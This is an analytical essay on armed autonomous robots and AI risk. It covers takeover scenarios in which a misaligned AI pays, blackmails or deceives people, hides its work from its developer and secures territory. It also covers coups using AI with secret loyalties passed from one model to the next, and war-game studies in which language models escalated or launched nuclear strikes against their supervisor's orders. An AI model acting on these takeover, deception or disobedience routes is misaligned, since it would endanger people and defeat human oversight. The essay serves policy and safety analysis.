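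*How will AIs be able to affect us if they're digital?*, a supplement on the book's website, argues that an AI without a body can still act beyond its owner's servers if it can reach users or the internet. It can pay, blackmail or trick people, or just ask them for help. Crime bosses have run their businesses from prison in a similar way. The supplement's real-life examples are small. Many users protested when OpenAI switched off ChatGPT-4o, a model that had flattered them without any plan to win supporters. Another language model caused hundreds of people to turn up for a Halloween parade that did not exist.

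Such cases show that a program's output can get people to act. But going to a parade takes an evening and gives nobody a reason for suspicion, whereas a takeover would need people to do harder things for longer without telling each other what they know or calling the police. The argument is stronger if the helpers don't know what they are helping with. MIRI's *What’s an example of how ASI takeover could occur?* describes a hypothetical AI that pays somebody online to do a task without revealing the task's purpose or that the customer is an AI.

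Yudkowsky and Soares think a sufficiently intelligent AI could make good use of today's robots, because software holds them back more than hardware does. They also think companies may hand over whole fleets without any prompting. The longer AI takes to become that intelligent, the more robots there will be for it to use. But they think a superintelligence might not need any robots if it had a couple of human assistants with access to a laboratory.

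Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, rejects the idea that powerful AI will inevitably turn on people, but he also doubts that a hostile AI would need a physical presence to take over the world, since people often act on behalf of others they have never met. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he calls the lack of a body the "best possible counterargument" to the claim that such an AI could take over. He replies that it could build its own robots or take control of existing ones, such as self-driving cars. No treaty on weapons would cover those cars.

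### Karnofsky's arithmetic

In a 2022 essay for Cold Takes, Karnofsky assumes AIs that are about as capable as people, rather than superintelligent, and can do anything a person could do while working remotely from a computer. He then asks how many of them there could be.

The answer depends on the difference between the cost of creating a model and the cost of running it. Karnofsky measures both in arithmetic operations and takes his estimates from a report by the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra. He assumes that somebody trains the first such model in about 2036 using 10³⁰ operations, and that each running copy needs 10¹⁴ operations a second. After training, the developer can use the same computing power to run copies:

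10³⁰ operations ÷ 10¹⁴ operations per second = 10¹⁶ seconds

A year has about 3.2 × 10⁷ seconds, so this is roughly 300 million years of work, or 300 million copies each working for a year. That is over a hundred times the number of people in the US armed forces, including reserves, and equal to about 6% of the world's 5 billion people of working age. The copies could then earn money and rent more computers.

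These inputs are rough. Karnofsky assumes that running each copy takes a tenth of the computing power in Cotra's central estimate. Using her figure with the same training compute gives 30 million copies, still more than ten times the size of the US armed forces. Amodei's newer estimate is based on the computers he expected companies to have by about 2027. He thinks the hardware used to train a powerful model could run millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. A million of those would do as much thinking as 10 to 100 million people, so the two estimates are fairly close.

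However, the copies resemble an army only in number. They cannot guard a gate, and they all stop working if somebody cuts the power.

### How AIs without bodies might hold territory

Karnofsky acknowledges that if AIs openly turned on people, governments could attack or shut down the few places where most of the servers are. The AIs would therefore need at least one "AI headquarters", a property where they could run servers and factories without interference. His Cold Takes essay describes several ways they could get one.

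The AIs could recruit people with money, promises or threats, and have them rent servers and buy land. The property would officially belong to those people, so the authorities might see nothing odd about it. The AIs could also stay where they were and deceive the company that ran them by making it look as if they were all working on its business. If they were already operating many drones and other military equipment, Karnofsky thinks they could fairly easily defend some territory or make a deal with a government.

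The headquarters would then earn money, buy more land and computers, and build weapons. Eventually it might become dangerous enough that governments would hesitate to attack it, as they do with many small countries. Its purpose could remain unclear for a long time, and the AIs could spread themselves over several sites.

In this account, armed robots are a shortcut that an AI could do without. The plan does have a physical weakness, which is that the AI depends on computing hardware. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) explains that the most capable models run on expensive chips from one dominant supplier, in large data centres that need a great deal of electricity and cooling. Such a site is hard to hide and easy to bomb. If capable AI comes to need much less computing, it could run from smaller sites and this weakness would matter less.

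People might also hesitate to switch the AIs off. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) argues that an organisation can keep the legal right and the physical means to stop an AI, yet find it very hard to do so because its hospitals, payments or deliveries depend on the AI. Independent backup systems and staff who still know how to do the work would make stopping the AI easier.

### Power stations, repairs and chips

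An AI that killed or displaced everyone would still need electricity, spare parts and new chips, all of which people provide today. Cotra (2026), in *Self-sufficient AI*, proposes watching for the point at which AIs could survive and multiply indefinitely without humans. They would need robots to mine quartz, make chips and maintain power plants, but those robots would not have to be armed.

In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Cotra and Timothy B. Lee debated when this might happen. Cotra, who now works for the AI evaluator METR, thought it would more likely than not happen within ten years. Lee, a journalist who has covered robotics for years, gave a median estimate of 50 years, with less than a 10% chance in the first 20 years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

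Lee and Cotra disagree partly about what limits robots. Lee thinks robots' hands are not as good as human ones, and that robots wear out too fast to be worth having if, for example, an elbow motor fails after a week. Cotra suspects the main problem is the software, which is improving quickly. They also disagree about knowledge that nobody has written down. Lee says that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. Cotra expects companies to train AIs on that work because automating it is profitable, and expects the AIs to learn the rest by trial and error.

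She guessed that tens of millions of people are needed to sustain today's AIs. Lee agreed that well before robots can do everything, an AI could run a society by giving instructions to people who wore cameras and earpieces. He thought this too would take tens of millions of people, and hoped they would not put up with it. Armed robots could matter most before an AI has its own mines and factories that run without human workers, because an AI that depended on tens of millions of unwilling people would need some way to make them obey. Cotra noted that if the number needed fell to thousands or hundreds, a few volunteers or coerced people might be enough.

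The need for robots therefore depends on what the AI wants. *AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* argues that an AI could destroy humanity and itself, or rule over people, without robots, but that it needs an industry that runs without people if it wants to outlive them. In the post's scenario, the AI first takes power in one country through human helpers and then builds the robots there, with chip factories as the main difficulty. Other countries could discover the project and attack it while the AI is still building.

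MIRI expects any period in which a superintelligence depends on people to be short. People are likely to hand over more and more infrastructure anyway, and the superintelligence could pay or manipulate them into building the rest. MIRI also expects it to design tiny machines that copy themselves as quickly as algae do. If that proves impossible, the AI would have to build ordinary factories, and people would have more time to react.

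Michael Vermeer of RAND, an American research organisation, led a small team that asked whether an AI could kill everyone through nuclear war, disease or climate change. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he reports that it would be very hard but not impossible. The AI would have to have extinction as an objective, control the physical systems that create the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating after society collapsed. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* replied that an AI that had already taken control would not need to hurry and could get some people to kill others, which has taken little technology in many genocides.

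The reply is persuasive, but it assumes that the AI has already won. Vermeer's conditions apply mainly to extinction, and an AI could rule people without meeting all of them.

A mathematical model in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) combines dependence and force. Suppose an AI does not care about people and wants what they have. Write D for how much it depends on them, C for what a conflict would cost it, and S for the share of resources that people need. They keep their leverage only while

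D + C > S

Robots can change both terms on the left. A robot that can repair a power line lowers D, and an armed robot under the AI's control lowers C. Armed robots that remain under human control raise C, so buying them could make people safer or less safe, depending on who ends up controlling them.

### The objection that an army would win

Some sceptics think existing armies would stop an AI from building a military force of its own. They argue that no great power would let another force on its territory grow stronger than its own, and that somebody would notice the factories, materials and transport the AI needed. If it recruited a violent cult instead, they say, the police and the army would deal with the cult. New weapons also take time to develop, however clever the designer. The F-35 fighter took about fifteen years from initial design to large-scale production.

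This is a good objection if an AI must build an army from nothing, but it might not have to match an army weapon for weapon. *Stuxnet, not Skynet* argues that an AI would only have to defeat governments and armed forces as organisations, because individuals would put up almost no resistance afterwards. False information or divisions among commanders could cause that defeat before any tanks were deployed.

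The objection assumes that the army fights on the human side. Automating the army weakens the objection further if a general model already runs the command software, as in the takeover argument above, because the AI would then have no opposing army to defeat. If the drones run narrow programs and people command them, automation strengthens the objection, because the army could attack a rogue data centre sooner and with less risk to soldiers.

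Even an AI in command of armed robots would need fuel, ammunition and repairs, and people would still supply most of these. It could probably use the robots for days or weeks before shortages began to matter. That might be enough time to seize a capital, but not nearly enough to hold a continent, and other countries would have their own armies.

### What limits on drones could achieve

Each version of the argument has a different implication for policy.

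| The AI in question | What it would need first | What limits on armed drones would change |
|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence | Internet access, money and a few helpers | Very little |
| Hundreds of millions of human-level AIs | Territory safe from shutdown | They would remove one way to defend it |
| An AI that wants to outlive humanity | Robots that can run mines, power plants and chip factories | Little, because these robots are unarmed |
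| An AI that still needs human labour | A way to make many people obey | Possibly a lot |
| An AI too weak to defeat an army | Command of the army | A lot, if the limits keep general models out of command |

Anyone who worries only about the first row has little reason to work on drones. But weaker AIs will probably come before stronger ones, and limits on drones could help until the stronger ones arrive, even if Yudkowsky and Soares are right about what happens then.

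Limits on weapons would also miss most robots. Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues (2025) warn in *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* that millions of civilian robots, including cars and delivery drones, could be "a software update away" from serving a hostile AI. Robots of all kinds already far outnumber the US government's civilian and military staff. Vermeer and colleagues recommend building robots for specific tasks, requiring them to meet a security standard, and banning the most dangerous combinations of abilities. If an AI would need robots but not armed ones, these measures would reduce the danger more than a ban on autonomous weapons.

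### Evidence that would favour either side

Cotra wants someone to map the whole supply chain that produces and powers AI, and to track how many people it needs. If that number fell from tens of millions to a few thousand, it would strongly support the view that an AI could soon do without people. Cotra and Lee would both watch the number of humanoid robots and the quality of their hands, and Lee would especially watch their cost and ease of repair. If robotics advances quickly but companies still find it cheaper to pair specialised machines with a human helper, he would conclude that people remain hard to replace.

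Better evidence on persuasion would also help. An experiment in which an AI got strangers to finish a long and demanding project without learning its purpose would be much stronger evidence than a crowd at a parade. A case of an AI renting or stealing computers and keeping them unnoticed for months would also be useful, as would tests of hacking ability. If capable models repeatedly failed at such tasks, an AI would have more need of armed robots that someone else had already built.

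War games could test more directly how much armed robots would help a misaligned AI. One team would play the AI, with the same abilities each time, first against an ordinary army and then against an automated one. If it won about equally often, a lack of armed robots would not be what limits such an AI. If it won only against the automated army, the case for keeping general models out of military command would be much stronger.

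## The case that the main danger is the people in command

An army of robots could be dangerous even if its software had no aims of its own and followed every order, because its commander might use it to seize power or to stay in office illegally. Researchers call it an AI-enabled coup when a few people take power illegitimately, using AI in place of the human helpers they would otherwise need.

Making AI obedient doesn't remove the danger from the people who command it. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that a perfectly aligned AI would still be catastrophic if it loyally served someone staging a coup.

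### Why rulers need people who obey

A ruler who wants to turn an ordinary army on parliament needs many people to cooperate, and soldiers decide whether to cooperate partly by watching one another. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought, explained this in a podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, drawing on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Singh argues that few soldiers want to fight their own side, so most back whoever they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to look as if they have already won. They capture a radio station, announce that the army is behind them and hope nobody contradicts them. Some call the senior officers to a meeting, declare that everyone present has agreed, and wait to see if anyone objects. Davidson thinks a tenth of an army could win this way if the rest believed their colleagues had joined the plotters.

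When a unit refuses to join a coup, the plotters lose that unit, and other units learn that the coup may fail. Davidson and his co-authors think coup attempts are rare in mature democracies because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be loyal too.

### How a few people could control an automated army

Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out the main version of the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* in April 2025. The paper is about AI that surpasses top human experts in fields such as strategy and hacking, and robots that can fully replace soldiers. No army has such robots today. The paper describes three things that would make coups easier.

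The simplest case is singular loyalty, in which developers openly build AI to obey one leader. In an army, this would be a flaw in the chain of command. In one of the paper's scenarios, officials rush to buy robot soldiers because of tension with a rival power. Developers train the robots to follow both the law and the head of state, but nobody makes clear which comes first when the two conflict, so the robots carry out some illegal orders.

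A president could publicly demand military robots that obey him, arguing that soldiers already answer to the commander-in-chief. Davidson told Filan that US law as written might allow this, though he thinks it would defeat the Constitution's purpose of limiting the president's control over the military. Davidson expects such a president to use little force. The robots might clear a protest that soldiers would have left alone, and people would gradually realise that nobody could stop the president.

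AI could also have a secret loyalty to a particular person or group. The authors worry most about the head of an AI company whose own AI systems have replaced its engineers. The executive could order these systems to hide a loyalty in the next model, which would hide it in the one after that, until some later model helped write the software for weapons. Davidson thinks secret loyalty faces greater technical obstacles than open loyalty. Somebody might keep a copy of the model and discover the loyalty years later with better tests. An automated army would also contain hundreds of different AI systems, and one company's model might not be able to corrupt enough of them.

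Finally, a few officials or executives might have exclusive access to AI far more capable than anyone else's. They could use it to hack an automated army, or to build their own force in automated factories, without any workers who might report them. Today a private army needs so many people and so much time that a government would notice it. Of the paper's military routes, only the secret build-up would work if the state's own army had no robots.

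### The same coup with soldiers and with robots

Suppose a president has lost an election and orders the army to occupy parliament before it can confirm the result. The table shows who could obstruct the order.

| Step | Army of soldiers | Automated army loyal to the president |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Generals and staff officers may object or leak the plan | A few aides may object, if the president needs any |
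| Legal advice | Military lawyers may call the order illegal | Nobody, unless an order needs a lawyer's approval |
| Moving to the capital | Unit commanders, pilots, drivers and air controllers may refuse or delay | Network operators may refuse, if they can block orders |
| Entering parliament | Every squad may stop at the door | Nobody |
| Holding the city | Thousands of soldiers may desert or change sides | Technicians may stop charging, arming and repairing the robots |

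The engineers who wrote the robots' software may have left the company years before a coup, and technicians may strike too late to save parliament.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. If a coup needs n people to cooperate, and each independently refuses with probability r, the chance that all of them cooperate is

P(all cooperate) = (1 − r)ⁿ

Suppose each key person in a coup has a 20% chance of refusing to take part, and each decides independently. If the coup needs ten such people, the chance that none of them refuses is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. If it needs only two, the chance is 64%. Real soldiers watch what the others do, so one early refusal may lead to many more. Robots that run the same software are even less independent than soldiers. If one of them accepts an order to enter parliament, all the others probably will too.

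### Seoul, December 2024

South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law at 22:27 on 3 December 2024 and sent troops to the National Assembly, whose members could vote to end it. *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders* (Won, 2025) describes the people in the military and police who hindered him. The troops' helicopters needed permission from Colonel Kim Moon-sang to fly over Seoul. He refused three times because nobody would tell him clearly what the flight was for, and the helicopters arrived 40 minutes late. Seven legal officers in the military's counterintelligence command objected to an order to seize the election commission's servers. The legal director of the Army's 1st Corps advised that the declaration was unconstitutional, and the corps sent no troops, although other units did. The national police chief sent officers to the Assembly but did not carry out an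 order to arrest its members.

Amnesty International's *A 6-hour lesson from Korea* (2025) reports that thousands of civilians also blocked military vehicles and helped Assembly members climb over the walls. At 01:02 the Assembly voted to end martial law, and Yoon lifted it about six hours after declaring it. Won writes that the soldiers fired no shots at citizens and that nobody was hurt.

Lieutenant General Kwak Jong-geun, the head of the army's special forces, testified that Yoon had told him on a secure phone to drag out the people inside (The Korea Times, 2025). Yoon denied this in court (JURIST, *Impeached South Korea president denies ordering arrest of lawmakers*, 2025). But a second commander, Lee Jin-woo, later testified that Yoon had told him to break down the door and drag them out. Lee said he had thought the order was "not normal" (Asia Business Daily, *Former Capital Defense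 Commander Jinwoo Lee*).

The best-known refusal is now in dispute. Colonel Cho Sung-hyun received a medal for telling his troops not to cross the Seogang Bridge, which leads to the Assembly. One special prosecutor decided not to charge him, but in August 2026 a later one charged him with taking part in the insurrection. Asia Business Daily's *Do Not Cross Seogang Bridge* reports that the prosecutor accuses him of sending units towards the Assembly with batons and of not withdrawing them at once when Lee told him to remove Assembly members. Seoul Shinmun (2026) reports that one of his battalions entered the grounds, and that prosecutors believe he changed course only around the time of the vote. Cho's side says he recognised the order as illegal at about 00:43, some 20 minutes before the vote, and urged Lee to reconsider, according to Herald Business' *Was 'Suhoshin TF' organized in advance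 for martial law?*.

If the new prosecutor is right, Cho stopped helping once the coup looked likely to fail, much as Singh would expect. That is less heroic than the story behind his medal, but it still left the president with fewer troops. A robot would have no such reason to stop, since it has no career to protect and no fear of ending up on the losing side.

The delays worked partly because nobody had to fight the president's troops. The Assembly needed about two and a half hours to gather and vote, and every hesitation gave it more time. Robots that obeyed Yoon would probably have removed many of these delays. The crowd would have been weaker too, because standing in front of a truck stops it only if the driver is unwilling to run people over.

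### Soldiers who obeyed

Human soldiers are an unreliable safeguard. The Forethought paper cites a count of more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, nearly all of which needed soldiers who obeyed orders. In May 1980, South Korean paratroopers killed many civilians in Gwangju while putting down protests against military rule. Chun Doo-hwan, the general behind that year's coup, became president, and a court sentenced him to death only much later, as Lee (2026) recalls in *Special counsels call down fire and brimstone in insurrection cases*.

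Plotters can also choose their soldiers. Financial News (2026) reports that prosecutors allege the head of military counterintelligence blocked the promotion of generals who opposed martial law before December 2024. He testified that nobody in the military leadership supported martial law and that one general had been ready to resign over it, according to an earlier Financial News report (2026), but he is on trial and has a reason to say so.

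This history weakens the claim that people will refuse orders, but robots could still do harm. Obedient robots would do the most damage in countries where soldiers now expect one another to keep to the law. In a dictatorship whose troops already shoot when told to, robots might make less difference at first, but the ruler would no longer have to worry about the army changing sides. Davidson gave Filan the example of a military government in Ghana that handed back power because so much of society was unhappy with it. A government that could replace soldiers and workers with machines would have less reason to give up power.

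### Amodei's drone army

Dario Amodei reaches a similar conclusion from his fears about dictatorship. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he argues that today's autocrats are limited by their need for people to carry out their orders, because most people will do only so much that is inhumane. He imagines millions or billions of armed drones, each controlled locally by powerful AI, with an even more powerful AI coordinating them worldwide. He thinks such a force could defeat any army and suppress dissent at home by following every citizen.

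He is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, which combines advanced AI with an autocratic government and a surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next. They have rules against turning the army on their own people, but AI tools need so few operators that a government might get around those rules. He then lists autocracies with large data centres, followed by AI companies, although he heads one himself, Anthropic.

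Amodei still wants democracies to have these weapons, because he sees no other way for them to defend themselves against autocracies that have the same weapons. His main fear is "too small a number of 'fingers on the button'". He doesn't expect nuclear weapons to solve the problem, since powerful AI might find the submarines that carry them or interfere with the people who operate them. Other countries could build drones, but he thinks these would help only if the AI behind them was about as good as their opponent's.

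Amodei describes a billion drones that follow people around as possible only with much more powerful AI, and they are far beyond anything an army has ordered. He also thinks surveillance and propaganda alone might be enough to take over a country. Davidson and his co-authors likewise describe leaders who use AI, without any robots, to win elections, prosecute opponents and remove legal checks. Limits on armed robots would not prevent these methods, though a ruler who used them would still have to rely on human soldiers if people resisted.

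Davidson told Filan that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States was about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He got there roughly by imagining two steps with a 40% chance each, which multiply to 16%, and then wondered whether to go higher because a president and a company could each try. The estimate has no end date and includes coups without armed robots, so it doesn't show how much robots add to the danger. He thought Russia and China were at greater risk because their leaders have already removed most of the checks on their power.

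### Machines that refuse illegal orders

Davidson and his co-authors propose that developers train military AI to obey the law and refuse illegal orders, as soldiers are already required to do. The AI should refuse even if a commander insists that the order is legal. Today's military AI simply follows instructions, and its human operators are responsible for keeping to the law.

A machine might refuse illegal orders more reliably than a soldier. It would not fear a court martial, and its developers could test it on thousands of simulated coups before arming it. But a coup rarely looks plainly illegal while it is happening. South Korea's constitution allows a president to declare martial law, and on the night of 3 December 2024 a robot ordered to the National Assembly would have had to judge within minutes whether the declaration was valid. If it gave the president the benefit of the doubt,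 it would have obeyed the order.

The paper considers three ways for AI to settle unclear cases, and finds a danger in each:

- It could follow the intentions of whoever wrote its rules, which would give the writers too much power.
- It could defer to a committee or court, but the members could then stage a coup themselves.
- It could interpret the rules on its own, and might accept a loophole that nobody had foreseen.

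Davidson suggested to Filan that an AI could instead predict how the Supreme Court would rule if the judges were acting in good faith. The paper's firmest advice is to search for as many strange cases as possible and test the AI on them before using it.

Simple procedural rules may be easier to get right. Colonel Kim kept the helicopters waiting by applying a rule that aircraft must state their purpose before crossing the capital, and he did not need a theory of the constitution to do it. Developers could give a machine similar rules, such as never entering a parliament building without the speaker's written consent.

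Refusal may also fail to stop a coup. Davidson pointed out that if a tenth of the robots obeyed a plotter and the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis, the plotter could still win. Somebody would have to order the other robots to defend the government, and those robots would have to recognise that person's authority.

### Dividing control

The same researchers also propose ways to prevent any one person from commanding enough robots for a coup. An army could put each junior officer in charge of a small group, so that a general could reach the robots only through many human subordinates. It could also let robots act in large groups but require several people to approve their orders and let a court veto them. Forethought also proposes geofencing, software that stops a weapon from working in certain places. It notes that only a Defense Department directive governs autonomous weapons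 in the United States, and that the government could withdraw it at any time.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei proposes that judges or a legal review panel might hold an off switch for fully autonomous weapons. He also wants to ban the use of these weapons inside the United States, including by the police. The Forethought paper suggests a similar rule with an exception for use against foreign invaders. A country like Ukraine would need that exception, but a president planning a coup could exploit it by describing protesters as foreign agents.

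Dividing control among several people slows decisions. They can easily approve an operation in the capital in peacetime, but not every shot at an incoming missile. Armed forces could accept the delay for robots that might be used against a parliament and exempt ship defences such as the Phalanx gun, which are of little use in a coup.

Buying from several suppliers would make a secret loyalty less dangerous, because no single company could control the whole force. Davidson imagines two companies' AI systems on each robot, with one steering it and the other able to shut it down. This fails if both suppliers used the same AI to write their software, so the paper also recommends that the underlying AI come from independent developers.

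Auditors would look for hidden loyalties directly, and would need the model, its training data, the training code and a record of every change. Developers could also record a digital fingerprint of the finished model so that inspectors could later check that nobody had altered it.

The authors admit that a determined leader could remove many of these protections. They still expect the protections to help, partly because other powerful people could defend rules that already exist, and partly because many leaders might try to seize power only if they had an easy opportunity.

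### Who controls a machine that can say no?

An army may not want weapons that disobey, because a robot that wrongly decided an order was illegal could leave soldiers without support in battle. People who fear a takeover by misaligned AI have another reason to object, because an AI that can overrule its commander is already partly outside human control.

A robot that refuses an order but stays where it is and lets people switch it off leaves them in control, even if it has misjudged the order, while one that fights its commander to protect the constitution does not. The separate, hard-coded off switch suggested in the Forethought paper fits the first kind of robot, because it would work even if the AI's judgement was faulty. But whoever held the switch could disarm the army, so a plotter would want it too.

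Filan also worried that machines might enforce the law too well. The United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and he thought it was probably good that parts of a state could sometimes break away. Davidson agreed that this was a hard question and said that a country with an automated army would have to answer it. If California declared independence and most Americans supported it, the robots would either intervene or do nothing, and their developers would have settled that choice years earlier, perhaps without noticing.

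The dangers from commanders and from AI can also combine. Davidson and his co-authors describe a leader who stages a coup with AI that seems loyal but is secretly misaligned. The coup might succeed for a while, until the AI took power from the leader. A leader who understood this risk would have a selfish reason not to try, but Davidson doubts that the risk would deter someone who had tested the AI and found nothing wrong.

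## The case that the main danger is error and escalation

Autonomous weapons could cause a disaster that nobody intended. A classifier might mistake buses for troop carriers, or two fleets of drones might start shooting at each other by mistake, even if every commander was loyal and no software had aims of its own. Paul Scharre, who led the Pentagon team that wrote the first American policy on autonomous weapons, has warned of such accidents for years. Many military AI researchers share his concern, as does the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which also has a moral objection that would remain even if the weapons never malfunctioned.

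### One mistake in many copies

All weapons sometimes fail, and Scharre (2016) argues in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that what matters is how much damage a system can do before somebody corrects it. That depends on the task, the surroundings and how long people need to notice the failure and intervene. An operator who must approve each attack can stop after the first bad one, or before it, whereas an autonomous gun may keep firing at the wrong targets until it runs out of ammunition.

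A loitering munition explodes only once, so the danger comes from launching hundreds with the same fault. Automated weapons have attacked their own side before, as when American Patriot missile batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Scharre fears that large numbers could do this at once because of a software error, a hacker, an enemy trick or surroundings the developers didn't foresee. Testing makes such a failure less likely but can't rule it out, because there are too many possible situations to test.

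Soldiers also make mistakes, but they rarely all make the same one on the same day. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 gunners each have a 1% chance of firing at the wrong target on any given day, independently of one another. On an average day, about ten will. Suppose instead that 1,000 drones share a fault that has a 1% chance each day of making every drone attack the wrong target. The average is still ten wrong attacks a day, but the army might see none for months and then a thousand in a single day.

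Having people nearby may not help if they can't find the fault quickly. In a review of one of Scharre's books, AI and Faith retells his example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm. A runaway program there made 4 million trades in 45 minutes while the firm's engineers tried to work out what was wrong. Knight lost $460 million, more than all its assets.

### A good classifier in a crowded area

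A classifier can be quite accurate and still pick mostly civilian targets, because there are usually far more civilian vehicles than military ones. Suppose that an area contains 50 military vehicles and 10,000 civilian ones. The classifier recognises 95% of the military vehicles and wrongly flags 1% of the civilian ones. It then flags about 48 military vehicles and 100 civilian ones, so the share of its targets that are really military is

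(0.95 × 50) ÷ (0.95 × 50 + 0.01 × 10,000) = 47.5 ÷ 147.5 ≈ 32%

The same classifier would perform very differently elsewhere.

| Invented area | Military vehicles | Civilian vehicles | Correct flags | False flags | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busy district | 50 | 10,000 | 47.5 | 100 | 32% |
| Country roads | 50 | 500 | 47.5 | 5 | 90% |
| Nearly deserted front line | 50 | 50 | 47.5 | 0.5 | 99% |
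| Busy district after most of the troops have left | 5 | 10,000 | 4.75 | 100 | 5% |

A developer who tested the classifier on equal numbers of military and civilian vehicles would get the 99% in the third row and might think it was ready for use anywhere. To reach 90% in the busy district, the classifier would have to wrongly flag no more than about one civilian vehicle in 1,900, without missing more military ones than it does now. The commander's choice of area therefore matters as much as the software, and so does the timing, since the troops may leave between the launch and the attack.

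Mistaken identifications would probably not be spread evenly. If a local make of delivery truck looks like an army truck, every munition with the same classifier may attack those trucks. An operator who had to approve each target could notice the pattern, given enough time and a clear picture.

### Machines reacting to machines

On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and then largely recovered within about half an hour, as automated trading programs reacted to one another faster than people could follow. Scharre worries about a military equivalent, which he called a "flash war" in his interview with Luisa Rodriguez for 80,000 Hours.

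Two countries might patrol a strait with armed drones whose software answers any attack with r times as much force. If one drone mistakes a flare for a missile and fires, the nth reply will have rⁿ times the force of that first shot. If r is 1.5, the tenth reply will have about 58 times the force of the first shot. At five seconds per reply, that takes less than a minute. If r is 0.8, the tenth reply will have about a tenth of its force, and the clash will die out.

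Software could produce an r of 1.5 even though no sensible programmer would choose that value, for example if it overestimated the attack or if several systems answered it separately. Each country can test its own drones, but neither can test them against the software the other will use in a crisis. A human captain can also work with vague orders, such as Scharre's example of a commander who allows people to defend themselves but tells them not to start a war. Scharre doubts that AI systems would understand the consequences of their actions in the same way.

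Stock exchanges have circuit breakers that suspend trading when prices move too fast, but battlefields have none, as Scharre wrote in Foreign Policy (2018). No authority can halt both armies the way an exchange can halt all its traders. An army might also hesitate to slow down its own machines if its opponent's were faster. Scharre quotes Bob Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking what the United States would do if its competitors' machines made decisions faster, even if the decisions were bad.

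The comparison with trading has limits. A program can cancel a trade in milliseconds and make thousands more, whereas drones have to fly to their targets and eventually run out of ammunition. Scharre himself expects an exchange of missiles to last for hours and even a very fast ground invasion to take days. He thinks cyberattacks could unfold in minutes, but that ground warfare fought entirely at machine speed is 30 or 40 years away. Leaders would often have time to stop a war after the first clash, although the deaths by then might make that politically difficult.

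### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Armies want uncrewed weapons partly to keep their own soldiers alive. Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, argue that this could lead to more wars, because a government that loses fewer soldiers faces less political backlash for attacking. They assume for the sake of argument that the weapons kill no more civilians than soldiers would. By their reasoning, better software would make the problem worse, since more capable weapons can replace more soldiers.

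They expect the effects to depend on who is fighting. A strong state could invade a weak one with little opposition at home. The weak state, unable to kill many of the invader's soldiers, might turn to terrorism or assassination to deter it. States of similar strength might risk small clashes more often, and any of these could grow into a larger war. Fewer soldiers on the battlefield would also mean fewer people to report war crimes.

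If robots halved the deaths in each war but governments fought three times as many wars, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody knows whether the number of wars would rise that much. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely mostly on research about earlier military technologies. That research found that dominance did not always bring stability.

 

The loss of a machine may also give a government less reason to retaliate. In June 2019 Iran shot down an American surveillance drone, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that killing about 150 people would be disproportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft.

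Simmons-Edler and colleagues recommend that armies never send autonomous weapons into combat without a substantial number of people on the battlefield. Keeping soldiers in danger would keep war politically difficult, but few governments would want to explain that reasoning to the soldiers' families.

### Language models in simulated crises

Because armies are starting to use language models as advisers, researchers have tested how the models behave in imaginary crises. *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes an early experiment that put five models in charge of invented nations. The models could negotiate trade deals, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons, and another model worked out the consequences. Fujimoto and Benz report that every model escalated at first, although peaceful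 actions remained more common and nuclear strikes were rare. Those models are now obsolete, but a 2025 study of 12 later ones, which Fujimoto and Benz also describe, found that models sometimes launched nuclear strikes against their supervisor's orders.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games totalling 329 turns. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced what it would do and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

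In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield. No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its games without a deadline and in all of its games with one.

Three games included all-out nuclear war. A model chose it deliberately in one, and a rule that simulated accidents caused it in the other two. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more violent, and never replaced it with a milder one. Payne's counts include the two wars that this rule caused, so some of the tactical strikes may have been accidents too. The rule took effect in 86% of the games. Jacobs, in *Simulated war scenarios reveal AI's tendency to push toward nuclear strikes*, misreported that figure as the share of games in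 which the models chose actions beyond what their own reasoning supported.

The rules also rewarded escalation, so the 95% partly reflects how Payne designed the game. The side that took the more violent action generally gained territory, and a side with enough territory won.

League and Dawson (2026), two analysts at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, got a different result with looser rules. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, they let AI players set their own goals and propose any move. The players, acting for two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute, found ways out of the crisis even after one state received new tactical nuclear weapons. They used nuclear weapons only when the analysts told one side to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version just a few times, so they have a good hypothesis about the effect of goals but can't yet say how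 much of the escalation it explains.

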